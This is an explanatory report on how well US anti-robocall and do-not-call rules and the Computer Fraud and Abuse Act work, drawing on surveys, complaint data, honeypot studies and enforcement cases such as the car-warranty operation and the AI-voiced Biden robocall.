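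The FTC relied on two private surveys instead. Harris Interactive questioned 3,378 adults online in January 2004, and about 90% of those who had registered said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls. Customer Care Alliance, a consortium of customer-service companies, telephoned 851 adults between February and April 2004, and 87% of the registered ones reported fewer calls. On average they remembered about 30 calls a month before registering and 6 afterward, an 80% drop.

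GAO doubted that people could remember those numbers. Over 80% of the registered people in the second survey had signed up more than three months earlier, so they were estimating a monthly total from the previous year. Only 20% of the people that Customer Care Alliance approached took part, and they were older and richer than the general population. Harris drew its sample from a panel of computer users instead of choosing people at random. Customer Care Alliance's interviewers also wrongly described charity calls as prohibited, although this probably made the registry look less effective, because charities could still call.

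These objections weaken the 80% figure more than they weaken the claim that calls fell. If people had received 15 calls a month before registering, not 30, the fall to 6 would still be 60%. There would have been no fall only if they had remembered five times as many calls as they received. Another problem is that people probably register when the calls are at their worst, and some of those bad months would have been followed by quieter ones anyway. Neither survey can rule this out, because neither measured how calls to unregistered people changed over the same period.

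The FTC told GAO that it had found no evidence, even anecdotal, that contradicted the surveys. FTC's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2007* (2008) later cited an October 2007 Harris survey. Of the registered people in that survey, 18% said they got no telemarketing calls, 59% said they got far fewer than before and 14% said they got slightly fewer. This agrees with the earlier surveys, but many of these people were comparing their current calls with those of four years before.

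British regulators later found that registering with a similar list, the Telephone Preference Service, cut live sales calls by only about a third, according to Wired-Gov's *Measuring the effectiveness of the Telephone Preference Service* (2014). The study ran between September 2013 and May 2014, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2014). The gap between a third and 80% doesn't show that the American surveys were wrong about 2004, because some rogue companies ignored the British list and calling had become much cheaper by 2013.

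### Telemarketers' use of the list

Fewer companies download the list than in its early years, and this measure doesn't depend on anyone's memory. About 7,100 companies had paid for access by June 2004, and 6,242 paid in fiscal year 2007. From 2021 to 2025, only about 1,800 to 2,100 paid each year, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Including organizations that got the data free, the total fell from about 66,000 in 2007 to between 9,400 and 12,100 a year.

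A large drop in lawful cold calling would produce this pattern, but other changes could too. Companies may have merged, hired fewer and larger calling firms, or stopped checking the list while continuing to call. The number of companies also doesn't show how many calls each one made, and there is no figure from before the registry to compare it with. Neither GAO nor the FTC's 2007 report used telemarketing payrolls to evaluate the registry. Payrolls would have had a similar weakness, since they also fall when a company moves its call center abroad or replaces its staff with recordings.

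### Calls to people who had not registered

A telemarketer that can no longer call registered people may call everyone else more often. Goh, Hui and Png (2015), in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, looked for signs of this in the registration records. Numbers registered by 31 August 2003, the first wave, became off limits on 1 October, while later registrations took three months to take effect. A 1% larger first wave in a place was associated with 3.1% more new registrations there after 1 October. For example, in a hypothetical town with 10,000 early registrations and 1,000 later ones, 100 more early registrations would go with 31 more later ones.

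The researchers propose that the first people to register were those least interested in telemarketing offers. The people left off the list were better prospects on average, so telemarketers called them more, and the extra calls drove some of them to register too. HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui worked, says the researchers considered personal preferences and social influence as alternative explanations and rejected both.

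The study measured registrations, not calls, so its authors say only that the effect was "possibly" due to telemarketers. The timing supports that explanation, because a neighborhood's dislike of sales calls should not suddenly matter more on 1 October. But news of a legal fight over the registry could also have prompted registrations in October 2003, perhaps most of all in places where many people had already registered. Two federal judges had ruled against the registry in late September, Congress had quickly passed a law to confirm it, and the FTC suspended enforcement for the first week of October until an appeals court stepped in.

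*Social Interaction, Observational Learning, and Privacy* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2008), an earlier version of the research, is weaker evidence of displacement. It covers the first nine weeks of registration and concludes that diverted calls did more to make people register than copying their neighbors did. Telemarketers could not download the list until September, after those nine weeks had ended, so the registry could not yet have diverted any calls, though people may have registered because they expected more.

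If the 2015 explanation is right, the early surveys overstated how much the registry reduced total telemarketing. Suppose 100 households each get 30 calls a month, and 60 of them register. Their calls fall to 6 each, while calls to the other 40 households rise to 45 each. Registered people would correctly report an 80% fall, but total calls would fall only 28%, from 3,000 to 2,160. Using unregistered households as a comparison group would make the error worse, because the displaced calls went to them.

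This kind of displacement is easier to escape than most, because anyone who gets the extra calls can join the list for free. People who stay off the list may also want some of the calls. *Marketers stand to benefit from curbs on cold calls* (Hui 2014), by a co-author of the study, argues that the list saves companies the cost of calling people who would never buy. It cites a rise in American direct-marketing sales from $1.7 trillion in 2003 to $2.05 trillion in 2012. That is weak support, because the total covers all direct marketing, and prices rose by about a quarter, so sales fell slightly after inflation. The industry also fought the registry up to the Supreme Court, which suggests that many telemarketers did not expect to benefit from it.

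### What complaints measure

Since the registry opened, the FTC has treated complaints as a sign of how well it works. The agency's recent complaint counts, for fiscal years ending on 30 September, are in the data book.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Robocall complaints | Robocall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,008,987 | 3,427,949 | 68.4% |
| 2022 | 3,054,237 | 1,844,210 | 60.4% |
| 2023 | 2,118,808 | 1,157,748 | 54.6% |
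| 2024 | 2,085,410 | 1,099,229 | 52.7% |
| 2025 | 2,618,077 | 1,601,611 | 61.2% |

Complaints rose by 26% in 2025, and robocalls accounted for 94% of the increase. Robocalls' share of complaints rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, still below the 2021 share. The Federal Trade Commission says robocall complaints peaked in 2017 and attributes the decline since then to its enforcement work.

The complaints are unverified and come only from people who choose to file. They also mix violations of different rules. Sales robocalls are illegal, with few exceptions, whether or not the number is on the registry, so the FTC accepts robocall complaints from people who never registered. It accepts a complaint about a live caller only after checking that the number is on the list. Live-caller complaints, which numbered between 730,000 and 1.1 million a year from 2021 to 2025, are therefore the better guide to how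 often telemarketers violate the registry's rules.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls were about 48% lower in 2025 than in 2021. When it announced the figures, the FTC described this as a fall in the calls themselves, but the number of robocalls appears to have risen. Americans received an average of 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most since 2019, according to figures from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). The FTC received about one robocall complaint for every 19,000 robocalls, so a small change in people's willingness to complain could easily affect the number of complaints more than a large change in the number of calls.

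People may become less willing to complain for many reasons, such as no longer answering unknown numbers or concluding that complaining does nothing. GAO raised this possibility in 2005, when FTC staff called it a sign of success that complaints equaled only about 1% of registered numbers. That ratio was 0.9% in 2007 and 1.0% in 2025, even though robocalls became a national nuisance in between, so it is a poor guide to how the problem changed.

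Complaints to the FCC and the FTC do not always move together. Informal complaints to the FCC fell from 333,146 in 2018 to 135,268 in 2023, then rose 18% to 159,804 in 2024, according to In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Complaints to the FTC fell 2% that year, although the two agencies may not count over the same twelve months. Complaints still help the FTC identify the worst callers and the stories they tell, which it uses to choose cases and help companies block calls.

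### Companies that obeyed and callers that didn't

The early survey results make the most sense if a large share of telemarketing calls in 2003 came from companies that wanted to obey the law. Some of those companies still broke the rules, but regulators could find them and make them pay. AT&T, whose government-services unit ran the registry under contract, agreed to pay $490,000 in 2004 to settle an FCC investigation into its calls. The phone company Primus agreed to pay $400,000. Both also accepted compliance plans.

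Other callers never intended to comply, and some used the registry as a new way to defraud people. Four of the FTC's first ten lawsuits over the registry were against sellers of bogus protection, most of whom falsely promised to put people's numbers on a do-not-call list for a fee.

Internet calling then made it much cheaper to ignore the list. The debt collectors' trade group ACA International, summarizing an FTC report, says that internet phone services let scammers make many cheap calls from anywhere in the world. Altwlkany and colleagues add that unanswered calls cost the caller nothing. The registry partly helps companies that pay people to make each call, because calling people who don't want to hear from them wastes money. But a caller who uses a recording and an internet connection loses almost nothing by dialing everyone. The caller can also display a false number, so people who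 complain may not be able to say who called.

The penalties have not kept up with that volume. Since 2003 the Federal Trade Commission has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals in 173 cases, about eight a year, and collected nearly $400 million. In one case, the FTC alleged that Citizens Disability and its subsidiary had made tens of millions of illegal calls, and they agreed to pay $1 million to settle, which is at most about five cents a call. Impostors, who pretend to be a government office, a business or a relative, were among the most common subjects of complaints in 2025. Their calls are already fraudulent, so a fine for ignoring the registry adds little to the punishment they risk.

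## Robocall laws and the phone companies

Some robocalls are welcome, such as a notice that a school has closed. Congress and regulators first tried to control the rest with rules for callers, like those behind the Do Not Call registry. When callers learned to hide, the government turned to the phone companies, which carry every call and are much easier to find.

### Rules for callers, then for carriers

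The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice, as the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) explains. It also bans recorded or autodialed calls to cell phones. Both bans have exceptions, mainly for emergencies and for people who have consented. Unlike CAN-SPAM, the Act lets recipients of illegal calls sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. But a lawsuit is useful only if the caller can be identified and has money, so lawsuits mostly put pressure on ordinary companies.

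In 2009 the FTC added a broader ban on nearly all recorded sales calls to people who have not agreed to them in writing. The penalty can now exceed $50,000 per violation. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, judge that the FTC's rules have done little to stop robocalls. One reason they give is that robocalling pays so well that far more callers break the law than officials can afford to sue. The other is that calls are hard to trace. A call usually crosses several companies' networks, and each company knows only which network handed it the call. To find the source, an investigator has to ask the companies one at a time, a process called traceback.

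Congress responded with the TRACED Act at the end of 2019. Part of the Act makes callers easier to punish. The FCC no longer has to warn robocallers before proposing a fine, it can add a penalty for intentional violations, and it has four years to act, up from one.

The other part led the FCC to require phone companies to digitally sign the calls they carry over internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with extra time for smaller companies. An industry group now coordinates more than 300 tracebacks a month, and every company has to answer its requests within 24 hours. Phone companies must also file their plans for preventing robocalls in a federal database and may not accept calls from a company that isn't listed there. The FCC can therefore cut a company off from the rest of the network by removing its listing.

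### How a signed call works

The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN. Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The office's phone company first checks whether the office has the right to use the number it is displaying. It then creates a small digital token that contains the calling number, the company's name and a grade, known as an attestation level, that shows how much it knows about the caller:

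| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the number | A dentist's office calling from its own number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | A call center displaying a client's number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call handed over by a foreign company |

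The company signs the token with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate. Each company on the route passes the token along. The patient's phone company looks up the certificate, which contains a public key matching the secret one, and uses that key to check that nobody has altered the token. It can then use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it "Scam Likely".

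The certificates keep impostors from signing calls. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting one, and 11 approved organizations issue them, according to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Certificates expire, so a phone company has to show repeatedly that it is still entitled to take part. A company that breaks the rules can lose its certificate.

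A scam call can carry a valid signature. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves compare the signature to a postmark. If a swindler rents a number from a phone company under a real name, calls from it can properly receive an A rating, just as a spammer can buy a web domain and authenticate email from it.

The signature can also be lost along the route. Its format works only on internet-based phone networks. When a call passes through an older network, the equipment converts it to a format with no place for the signature, which is then lost for good even if the rest of the route is modern. Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*, add that modern carriers can also lose the signature. These carriers often end the incoming call session and start a new one to apply their own routing and billing, and the signature frequently disappears in the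 process.

These losses accumulate along the route. If each of four carriers independently had a 90% chance of preserving a call's signature, about 66% of signatures would reach the other end. In December 2025, 44.4% of calls arrived signed.

In 2021 standards bodies approved a way for the token to bypass older phone lines. The last carrier on modern lines copies the token to a database before passing the call to the older ones, and the receiving company looks it up using the two phone numbers. Adei and colleagues object that each database sends its records unencrypted to all the others, so many companies could see who calls whom across the country. They have built an encrypted alternative that adds a fraction of a second to each call. The approved version is still in early use.

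### Why the robocall counts disagree

Nobody counts every robocall in the United States. The best-known national totals are estimates that companies selling call-blocking apps make from their own data, using methods they do not fully publish. YouMail estimated 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021, according to TMCnet's *Robocalls See Slight Dip in 2022*. Its rival Robokiller estimated 72.2 billion, 43% more.

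Part of the disagreement is over what to count. The consumer group PIRG's monthly average of 2.56 billion for 2025 covers only scam and telemarketing calls. A total that also includes reminders and other automated calls came to 4.1 billion in December 2025. The companies may also differ over whether to count calls that carriers blocked before the phone rang.

PIRG's average fell for a time after 2019 but then rose, and in 2025 it was about 20% above the 2024 average of 2.14 billion. Altwlkany and colleagues also cite 15.6% growth in scam and telemarketing calls over the same period, so even the recent trend is uncertain by several percentage points.

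None of these series can show the effect of signing. In *U.S. Phones Received Over 4.3 Billion Robocalls in June* (2022), YouMail compared June 2022 with June 2021, the month of the signing deadline, found almost the same number of robocalls and concluded that the rule seemed to have made little difference. But this compares only two months and assumes that volume would otherwise have stayed level. The deadline also did not yet apply to many small carriers.

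Honeypots avoid some of these problems because their owners record every call that arrives. *Who's Calling* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020) described the first 11 months of one run by researchers at North Carolina State University, when it had up to 66,606 phone lines and the rate of unwanted calls was steady. By May 2024 it had received 10,056,650 calls over five years. The 2024 study found a long-term decline in robocalls of between 25% and 50%, which the researchers could not attribute to any single cause.

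The study's honeypot received about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021, when it began recording signatures, and about 3,450 a day afterward, a 52% drop. The signing deadline had passed four months earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that the deadline caused the drop, because so much else changed in those years. The pandemic came and went, carriers began blocking more calls, regulators stepped up tracebacks, and some scammers moved to text messages. Callers may also have learned to skip the honeypot's numbers, since it answers with a single "Hello" and never buys anything.

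Fewer calls do not necessarily mean less fraud, because a caller who chooses targets well can take more money with fewer calls. The researchers note that the money victims reported losing rose from 2022 to 2023, although the honeypot received fewer calls. In 2025 Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any method of contact.

Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) collected 8.7 million call records over nine months on more than 100,000 phone numbers, covering 65 countries. The United States was by far the biggest target. Scammers everywhere can use cheap internet calling, so it can't by itself explain why Americans get so many more of these calls.

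The researchers write that STIR/SHAKEN has "frankly, not been effective", but their honeypot can't establish this because it began years after the American mandate and has no earlier period for comparison. Comparing countries doesn't help either, because the United States adopted its rules in response to an unusually bad problem.

### How robocallers adapted to signing

Most unwanted calls to two honeypots were signed, which suggests that signing did not shut out illegal callers. The signed share of calls to the North Carolina honeypot rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. In 2024, 51% of its calls had an A, the highest level. At a separate commercial honeypot, which plays recorded replies to keep callers talking, 44% of calls had an A and only 18% were unsigned.

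Some of the increase would have happened even if robocallers had changed nothing, because more carriers were signing all the calls they handled. The large share of A grades is better evidence that robocallers adapted. Prasad and colleagues describe a growing trend of robocallers using legitimate numbers, which their carriers then authenticate. This defeats the main purpose of signing, which was to stop callers from displaying numbers that aren't theirs.

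The honeypots received a much higher share of signed calls than the 44.4% for calls in general in December 2025. This does not show that robocallers sign more often than everyone else, because the North Carolina honeypot uses internet phone lines, so calls to it are less likely to cross the older networks that destroy signatures.

Signing could still reduce robocalls indirectly. A signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, which can shorten a traceback, and it can help software decide which calls to block. In its 2026 notice, the FCC cites its second three-yearly report on the system, published in 2025, for both benefits. Neither benefit comes with an estimate of how many calls it prevented.

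Blocking by number alone works poorly, because callers change numbers constantly. Prasad and colleagues calculated that a blocklist made from consumer complaints to the FTC could have stopped at most 21% of the calls to the North Carolina honeypot and 12% of those to the commercial one. These figures assume that each number was on the list before its first call, but the honeypots usually received calls from a number before any consumer reported it.

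In May 2026 the FCC proposed fixes to the system, writing that some phone companies "are not living up to the task" and that grades need to become more trustworthy. It wants to write the definitions of A, B and C, which come from industry standards, into its own rules, along with a list of prohibited practices. The proposal would also repeal extensions that still let some companies delay signing calls, and make the company that deals directly with a caller responsible for choosing the grade. Carriers would face specific requirements for checking the companies that send them calls.

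The proposal addresses a conflict of interest. A small carrier that makes most of its money from high-volume callers also grades them, and it could lose business by grading them strictly. The threat of losing its certificate or its place in the federal database has to outweigh that revenue. Adei and colleagues put the number of American phone companies at more than 7,300, so a caller dropped by one has many others to try.

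### Cutting off the carriers

The FTC tried pressuring carriers through Project Point of No Entry, which targeted companies that let illegal calls into the country. Its 31 enforcement actions drew on 1,353 recorded robocalls that investigators had traced. Prasad and colleagues compared those recordings with calls to their own honeypot, counting all calls that played the same message as one campaign. They found that about 99% of the campaigns involved in the FTC's actions had stopped.

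At the North Carolina honeypot, 1,925 campaigns matched the FTC's recordings, and only 8 of them were still active in 2024. But the commercial honeypot, which received far more calls, picked up 94 matching campaigns that year, so more than 8 were still active.

The study also doesn't estimate how many campaigns would have stopped anyway. Many robocalls give a number to call back, and at the North Carolina honeypot more than half of these numbers were in use for less than a day. The honeypot received a campaign's calls an average of 387 days before the first call that investigators traced, so some campaigns had probably ended by the time the FTC acted. If a swindler records a new message, the study also counts the old campaign as stopped and the new message as a new campaign. The campaigns that survived got around the FTC in another way. One, which threatened to cut off people's electricity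 within 30 minutes, spread its calls over ten carriers.

Enforcement of this kind is also small in scale. The campaigns the FTC pursued accounted for 5.5% of the robocalls the researchers could group by message. Prasad and colleagues consider this a good result for 31 actions, and recommend using honeypots to identify campaigns sooner. The trade site Commsrisk argues in *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN* that regulators should concentrate on callback numbers. These have to work, while swindlers can fake the number they call from.

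### The car-warranty order

The clearest test of blocking came in 2022, when the FCC acted against a single operation run by Roy Cox and Aaron Jones. Court orders had banned Cox from telemarketing since 2013 and Jones since 2017, but they still ran a network of companies, including some in Panama and Hungary, whose robocalls offered to extend people's car warranties. The callers could not extend any existing warranty, and instead passed anyone interested to firms that sold new service contracts.

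Between January and March 2021 the network made about 5.19 billion calls to some 550 million phone numbers, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023). It displayed more than a million caller ID numbers, chosen to match the area code of the person it was calling. Many were real numbers that it had bought in bulk, so a simple check for nonexistent numbers would not have caught those calls.

On 7 July 2022 the FCC sent warning letters to eight carriers that had handled the calls and gave them 48 hours to stop. It also allowed every other phone company to cut off the traffic. On the same day, Ohio's attorney general sued many of the people and companies involved. On 21 July the FCC ordered all American phone companies to block the calls or drop the customers. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* calls this the first such order in the agency's history.

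Three companies published figures showing that car warranty robocalls fell sharply. YouMail, quoted in The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*, estimated how many calls got past carriers' filters. Robokiller's *Car warranty robocalls plummeted in late 2022* (2022) gave monthly national totals. Hiya's *Auto Warranty Scam* counted reports from users of its call-screening service.

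| Source | Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The National Interest, quoting YouMail | Calls a day that passed filters | About 5 million (June 2022) | Under 1 million (July 2022) | More than 80% |
| Robokiller | Calls a month | Nearly 1 billion (June 2022) | Fewer than 7 million (September 2022) | About 99% |
| Hiya | User reports a day | More than 25,000 (September 2021) | Fewer than 2,000 (September 2022) | About 92% |

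The calls fell steeply by all three measures, and the fall was too large to be an ordinary monthly swing. Estimates of the number of calls differ widely. YouMail's 5 million a day is about 150 million a month, less than a sixth of Robokiller's figure, and Hiya used its own honeypot to estimate about 10 million a month in early 2022. The true number of attempts seems to have been at the high end. The operation's call records show about 58 million calls a day in early 2021, while Robokiller's total for the whole year averages 36 million a day for all warranty callers combined. Carriers may have blocked many of the attempts before they reached a phone.

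YouMail had measured its 80% drop by 20 July, so the blocking order of 21 July probably didn't cause it. The letters and the Ohio lawsuit both date from 7 July, so nobody can separate their effects. Robokiller's figures seem to show a slower decline, of 43% in July and a further 40% in August, before the calls nearly disappeared in September. If that is right, much of the fall came after the order, which could have closed off the operation's remaining carriers.

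Most of the decline in YouMail's figures came before the FCC sent its letters. Warranty calls fell from nearly 30 million a day before November 2021 to about 5 million by June 2022, which accounts for about 25 million of the 29 million daily calls that disappeared. YouMail credited this drop to efforts across the industry. Robokiller's figures show a much smaller early decline, from about 1.1 billion calls a month in 2021 to 950 million in the first half of 2022. Both sets of figures could be right if carriers were blocking more of the calls while the operation kept dialing.

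The evidence that the action stopped this operation is stronger than the evidence that it reduced robocalls in general. YouMail's chief executive told CNN that calls from the Cox and Jones operation were "down to near zero", according to Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam* (2022). He said the remaining 500,000 to 1 million warranty calls came from other callers. The action had not targeted those callers, and their continued calls suggest that the market for warranties had not simply disappeared.

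It is unclear whether Cox, Jones or the people who dialed for them switched to another script. By September 2022 healthcare scams had become the most reported type in Hiya's data, followed by fake Amazon calls. But when the leading scam disappears, another takes first place even if its volume hasn't changed. Detecting a switch would require comparing the number of healthcare calls before and after July, and ideally tracing them to the same carriers.

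National totals don't settle the question. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in July* (2022) reported an 11.9% drop in all robocalls that month and attributed it mostly to the 4 July holiday and extra weekend days. By November the total was about 4.8 billion, higher than in June, and the total for 2022 was 50.3 billion, nearly the same as in 2021. These totals are consistent with other robocallers filling the gap, but also with a lasting reduction. According to figures in Commsrisk, the operation was responsible for more than 8 billion of the 227 billion robocalls since 2018, or about 3.5%. Monthly totals vary by more than that, so a fall of this size could easily go unnoticed.

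### Fines that nobody paid

In August 2023 the FCC fined the companies in the warranty network $299,997,000. The fine was $9,000 for each of 33,333 calls in a random sample, 36% of which had gone to numbers on the Do Not Call registry. That is about six cents for each of the network's 5.19 billion calls. The companies never replied to the FCC and never paid.

The FCC can't go to court to collect such a fine. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, as Fung explained in *FCC issues historic $300M fine against the largest robocall scam*, a CNN report. Rosenworcel asked Congress to change this. By the end of 2024 the FCC had referred ten unpaid fines for violations of the 1991 Act and its later amendments, including the ban on displaying a false number to defraud. The oldest referral dated from August 2018. According to the FCC, the government collected no fines or criminal penalties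 under those provisions in 2024.

Uncollected fines seriously weaken a law that relies on deterrence. In Becker's formula, raising the fine makes no difference if the offender expects never to pay it. Suppose a robocaller expects to earn $1 million and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of being fined $300 million. If the government always collected, the expected penalty would be $30 million. If it collected 1% of what it imposed, the expected penalty would be $300,000, and the calls would still be worth making. Cox and Jones had also ignored personal bans, which had no consequences for them until someone enforced them.

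Blocking doesn't depend on collecting money. The FCC used it again in late 2022 against a company that Rosenworcel said was responsible for up to 40% of scam calls about student loans. No before-and-after figures comparable to the warranty data appear to have been published for those calls.

### Calls with AI voices

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls, which displayed the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with them.

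In February 2024 the FCC unanimously ruled that the 1991 Act's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The ruling confirmed that callers who use AI voices need the same consent as callers who play a recording, and that people who receive such calls without consent can sue. Computer-generated speech had been common in robocalls for years, so the ruling mainly removed the argument that an AI clone of a human voice might be different.

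The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a false caller ID number with harmful intent. The fine did not depend on the new ruling, because this would have been illegal with a human impersonator too. The agency referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department that December. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

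Lingo Telecom, the carrier, had put the calls on the network with an A grade, although Kramer had no right to the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. Lingo needed the FCC's permission to keep operating, which gave it a reason to settle that Kramer lacked.

There appears to be no published count of AI-voiced robocalls from before and after the ruling, so its effect on their number is unknown. The clearest related evidence is about calls that respond to the person who answers. Prasad and colleagues found that 18% of the grouped calls at the commercial honeypot closely matched campaigns at the North Carolina one, and that the share rose to 33% when they included calls that began with the same words and then diverged. Many callers were evidently waiting for a reply before continuing, though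 a set of recordings can do that without AI.

The researchers expect AI voice services to make such calls more common. The services would also make the calls harder to count, because the study identified campaigns by grouping calls with nearly identical audio. An AI system that words each call differently could make one large campaign look like thousands of unrelated calls.

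## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and hacking

Hacking is unusually hard to count because the owner of a hacked computer may never find out about the break-in. The American law against it is older than the ones on robocalls and spam. Congress passed a first version in 1984, a year after the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear arsenal and nearly starts a world war. A House report on the bill mentioned the film, according to *Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Berris, 2023).

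The 1984 law covered only national security information, financial information and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 substantially rewrote it, and later amendments extended it to almost any device connected to the internet. It now bans seven kinds of conduct.

| What the Act bans | Example |
|---|---|
| Obtaining national security information through unauthorized access, then sharing or keeping it | Copying secret files from a military server for a foreign government |
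| Obtaining other protected information through unauthorized access | Reading a stranger's email after guessing the password |
| Trespassing in a government computer | Logging in to an agency's internal system out of curiosity |
| Fraud through unauthorized access | Breaking into a payroll system to add a fake employee |
| Damaging a computer | Sending a virus that erases files |
| Trafficking in passwords | Selling a list of stolen logins |
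| Extortion that involves a computer | Locking a hospital's files and demanding payment |

Federal prosecutors bring criminal cases under the Act. Since 1994 people and companies harmed by a violation have also been able to sue.

### How the Act became narrower

Most of these offences depend on whether a person acted "without authorization", which the Act doesn't define. A stranger who guesses a password clearly lacks it. The Act also covers people who exceed the access they have, and for years federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this included employees who opened files they were allowed to see but did so for a forbidden reason.

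In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the Act when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. Under the Court's test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or an area within it, whatever the purpose. A hospital clerk with access to billing records therefore doesn't break this law by reading a neighbor's bill, though the hospital can fire the clerk and other laws may apply. A clerk who uses a colleague's password to open psychiatric records probably does break it.

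The Court described limits on access as "gates" but did not decide whether a written rule counts as one without a password or other technical barrier. In 2022 a federal appeals court decided that public web pages have no gate, so a company that kept copying data from LinkedIn's public pages after LinkedIn told it to stop was not acting without authorization. But Berris also describes a lower court that thought a jury could find a violation when someone guessed the address of a page obviously meant to be private.

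The Justice Department narrowed the Act further in practice with a new charging policy in May 2022. It had published an earlier one in October 2016 (Dissent, 2016, *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*). The 2022 policy told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which means testing a system for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. It also told them not to bring cases based only on breaking a website's terms of service, such as by embellishing a dating profile. The policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it.

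### Who gets sued and prosecuted

Congress had outside hackers in mind when it wrote the law. To see whether the law reached them, Mayer, in *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016), collected federal court filings from 2012 by searching two legal databases and adding cases that the Justice Department had announced. Mayer reviewed about 600 filings, totaling some 20,000 pages. The final dataset had 325 civil filings and 106 criminal charging documents naming 133 defendants. Mayer read them once to identify the common kinds of case, then again to label each by the relationship between the parties and the alleged conduct.

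The civil cases were mostly disputes between businesses, or between businesses and people who had worked for them. Business disputes made up 73% of the filings, and only 12% were against strangers. In 30% of the filings, the defendant allegedly got past a technical barrier, most often with a stolen password. Six of the 325 filings involved malicious software. One lawsuit can produce several filings, so the shares for separate disputes could differ somewhat.

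Criminal cases came closer to what Congress intended, but how close depends on what counts as hacking. The table applies four definitions to the 133 defendants, using Mayer's counts.

| Definition of an outside hacker | Defendants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got past a technical barrier or disrupted a system with software | About 78 | 59% |
| Got past a technical barrier | 68 | 51% |
| Had no substantial relationship with the victim, or remained unidentified | 44 | 33% |
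| Got past a technical barrier by some means other than a login | 36 | 27% |

Mayer emphasizes the lower figures and concludes that most defendants engaged in minor, unsophisticated misconduct. That may understate the seriousness of cases involving passwords. In one recent case, prosecutors charged three people over an attack on a fantasy sports and betting website in which hackers tried stolen logins in bulk. The attack required little technical skill, but it was the kind of crime the Act was meant to stop. According to the Department of Justice's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime*, it compromised about 60,000 accounts and led to the theft of about $600,000.

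Mayer also writes that the most common kind of criminal case involved a low-level government employee mishandling data. This is true only if the other cases are split into small enough categories, because government employees accused of taking information accounted for 23 defendants, while 41 defendants had no substantial relationship with the victim.

Even so, Van Buren's conduct was not unusual. In 2012, 21 of the defendants were current or former government employees who had used a valid login to misuse a system, and 12 of them worked in law enforcement. The 2021 ruling would probably protect many of them today.

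The dataset covers one year, one person labeled it, and Mayer had taken part in litigation over two of the most disputed prosecutions under the Act. The dataset is public, so others can check the labels. A larger limitation is that it includes only people who were sued or charged. Hackers who were never identified are mostly missing, so the dataset can show how people used the law but not which kinds of hacking were common.

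### A month in prison per $100,000

Mayer's basic measure of deterrence divides the total prison time that courts imposed in a year by offenders' total gains that year. Good data on the gains from hacking don't exist, so Mayer used gains from domestic credit card fraud. For punishment, Mayer counted sentences under the Act, for identity theft, and for fraud with stolen card numbers.

Mayer found roughly one month in prison for every $100,000 gained. A second measure divided the yearly change in punishment by the yearly change in gains. For example, if courts imposed 10,000 months of prison in a year with $1 billion of fraud, and 10,500 months the next year with $1.2 billion, the average punishment in the first year would be one month per $100,000, but the additional fraud would bring only a quarter of a month per $100,000. Mayer found that punishment had fallen far behind the growth in gains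 and concluded that the law "cannot meaningfully deter cybercrime".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Mayer argues that the choice of data makes the law look tougher than it is, because hackers profit from much besides card fraud. But treating what banks and shops lose to card fraud as what thieves earn makes the law look weaker than it is, since a thief who sells a stolen card number gets only part of what the buyer spends. The measure also leaves out fines, lost jobs and the ordeal of an arrest, which Nagin considers a large part of what deters people.

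An average of one month could mean that everyone who steals $100,000 serves a month, or that 1 thief in 36 serves three years and the others go free. The criminologists' evidence suggests that the first would deter much more. Mayer's ratio can't distinguish the two, and no ratio of this kind measures whether anyone decided not to hack.

### The chance of facing charges

Federal prosecutors filed 138 cases in 2011 and 194 in 2014. The Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report* gives recent figures for its computer fraud category by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September.

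| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 182 | 203 |
| People charged | 264 | 409 |
| People sentenced | 173 | 172 |
| People charged, including cases with computer fraud as a secondary label | 344 | 489 |

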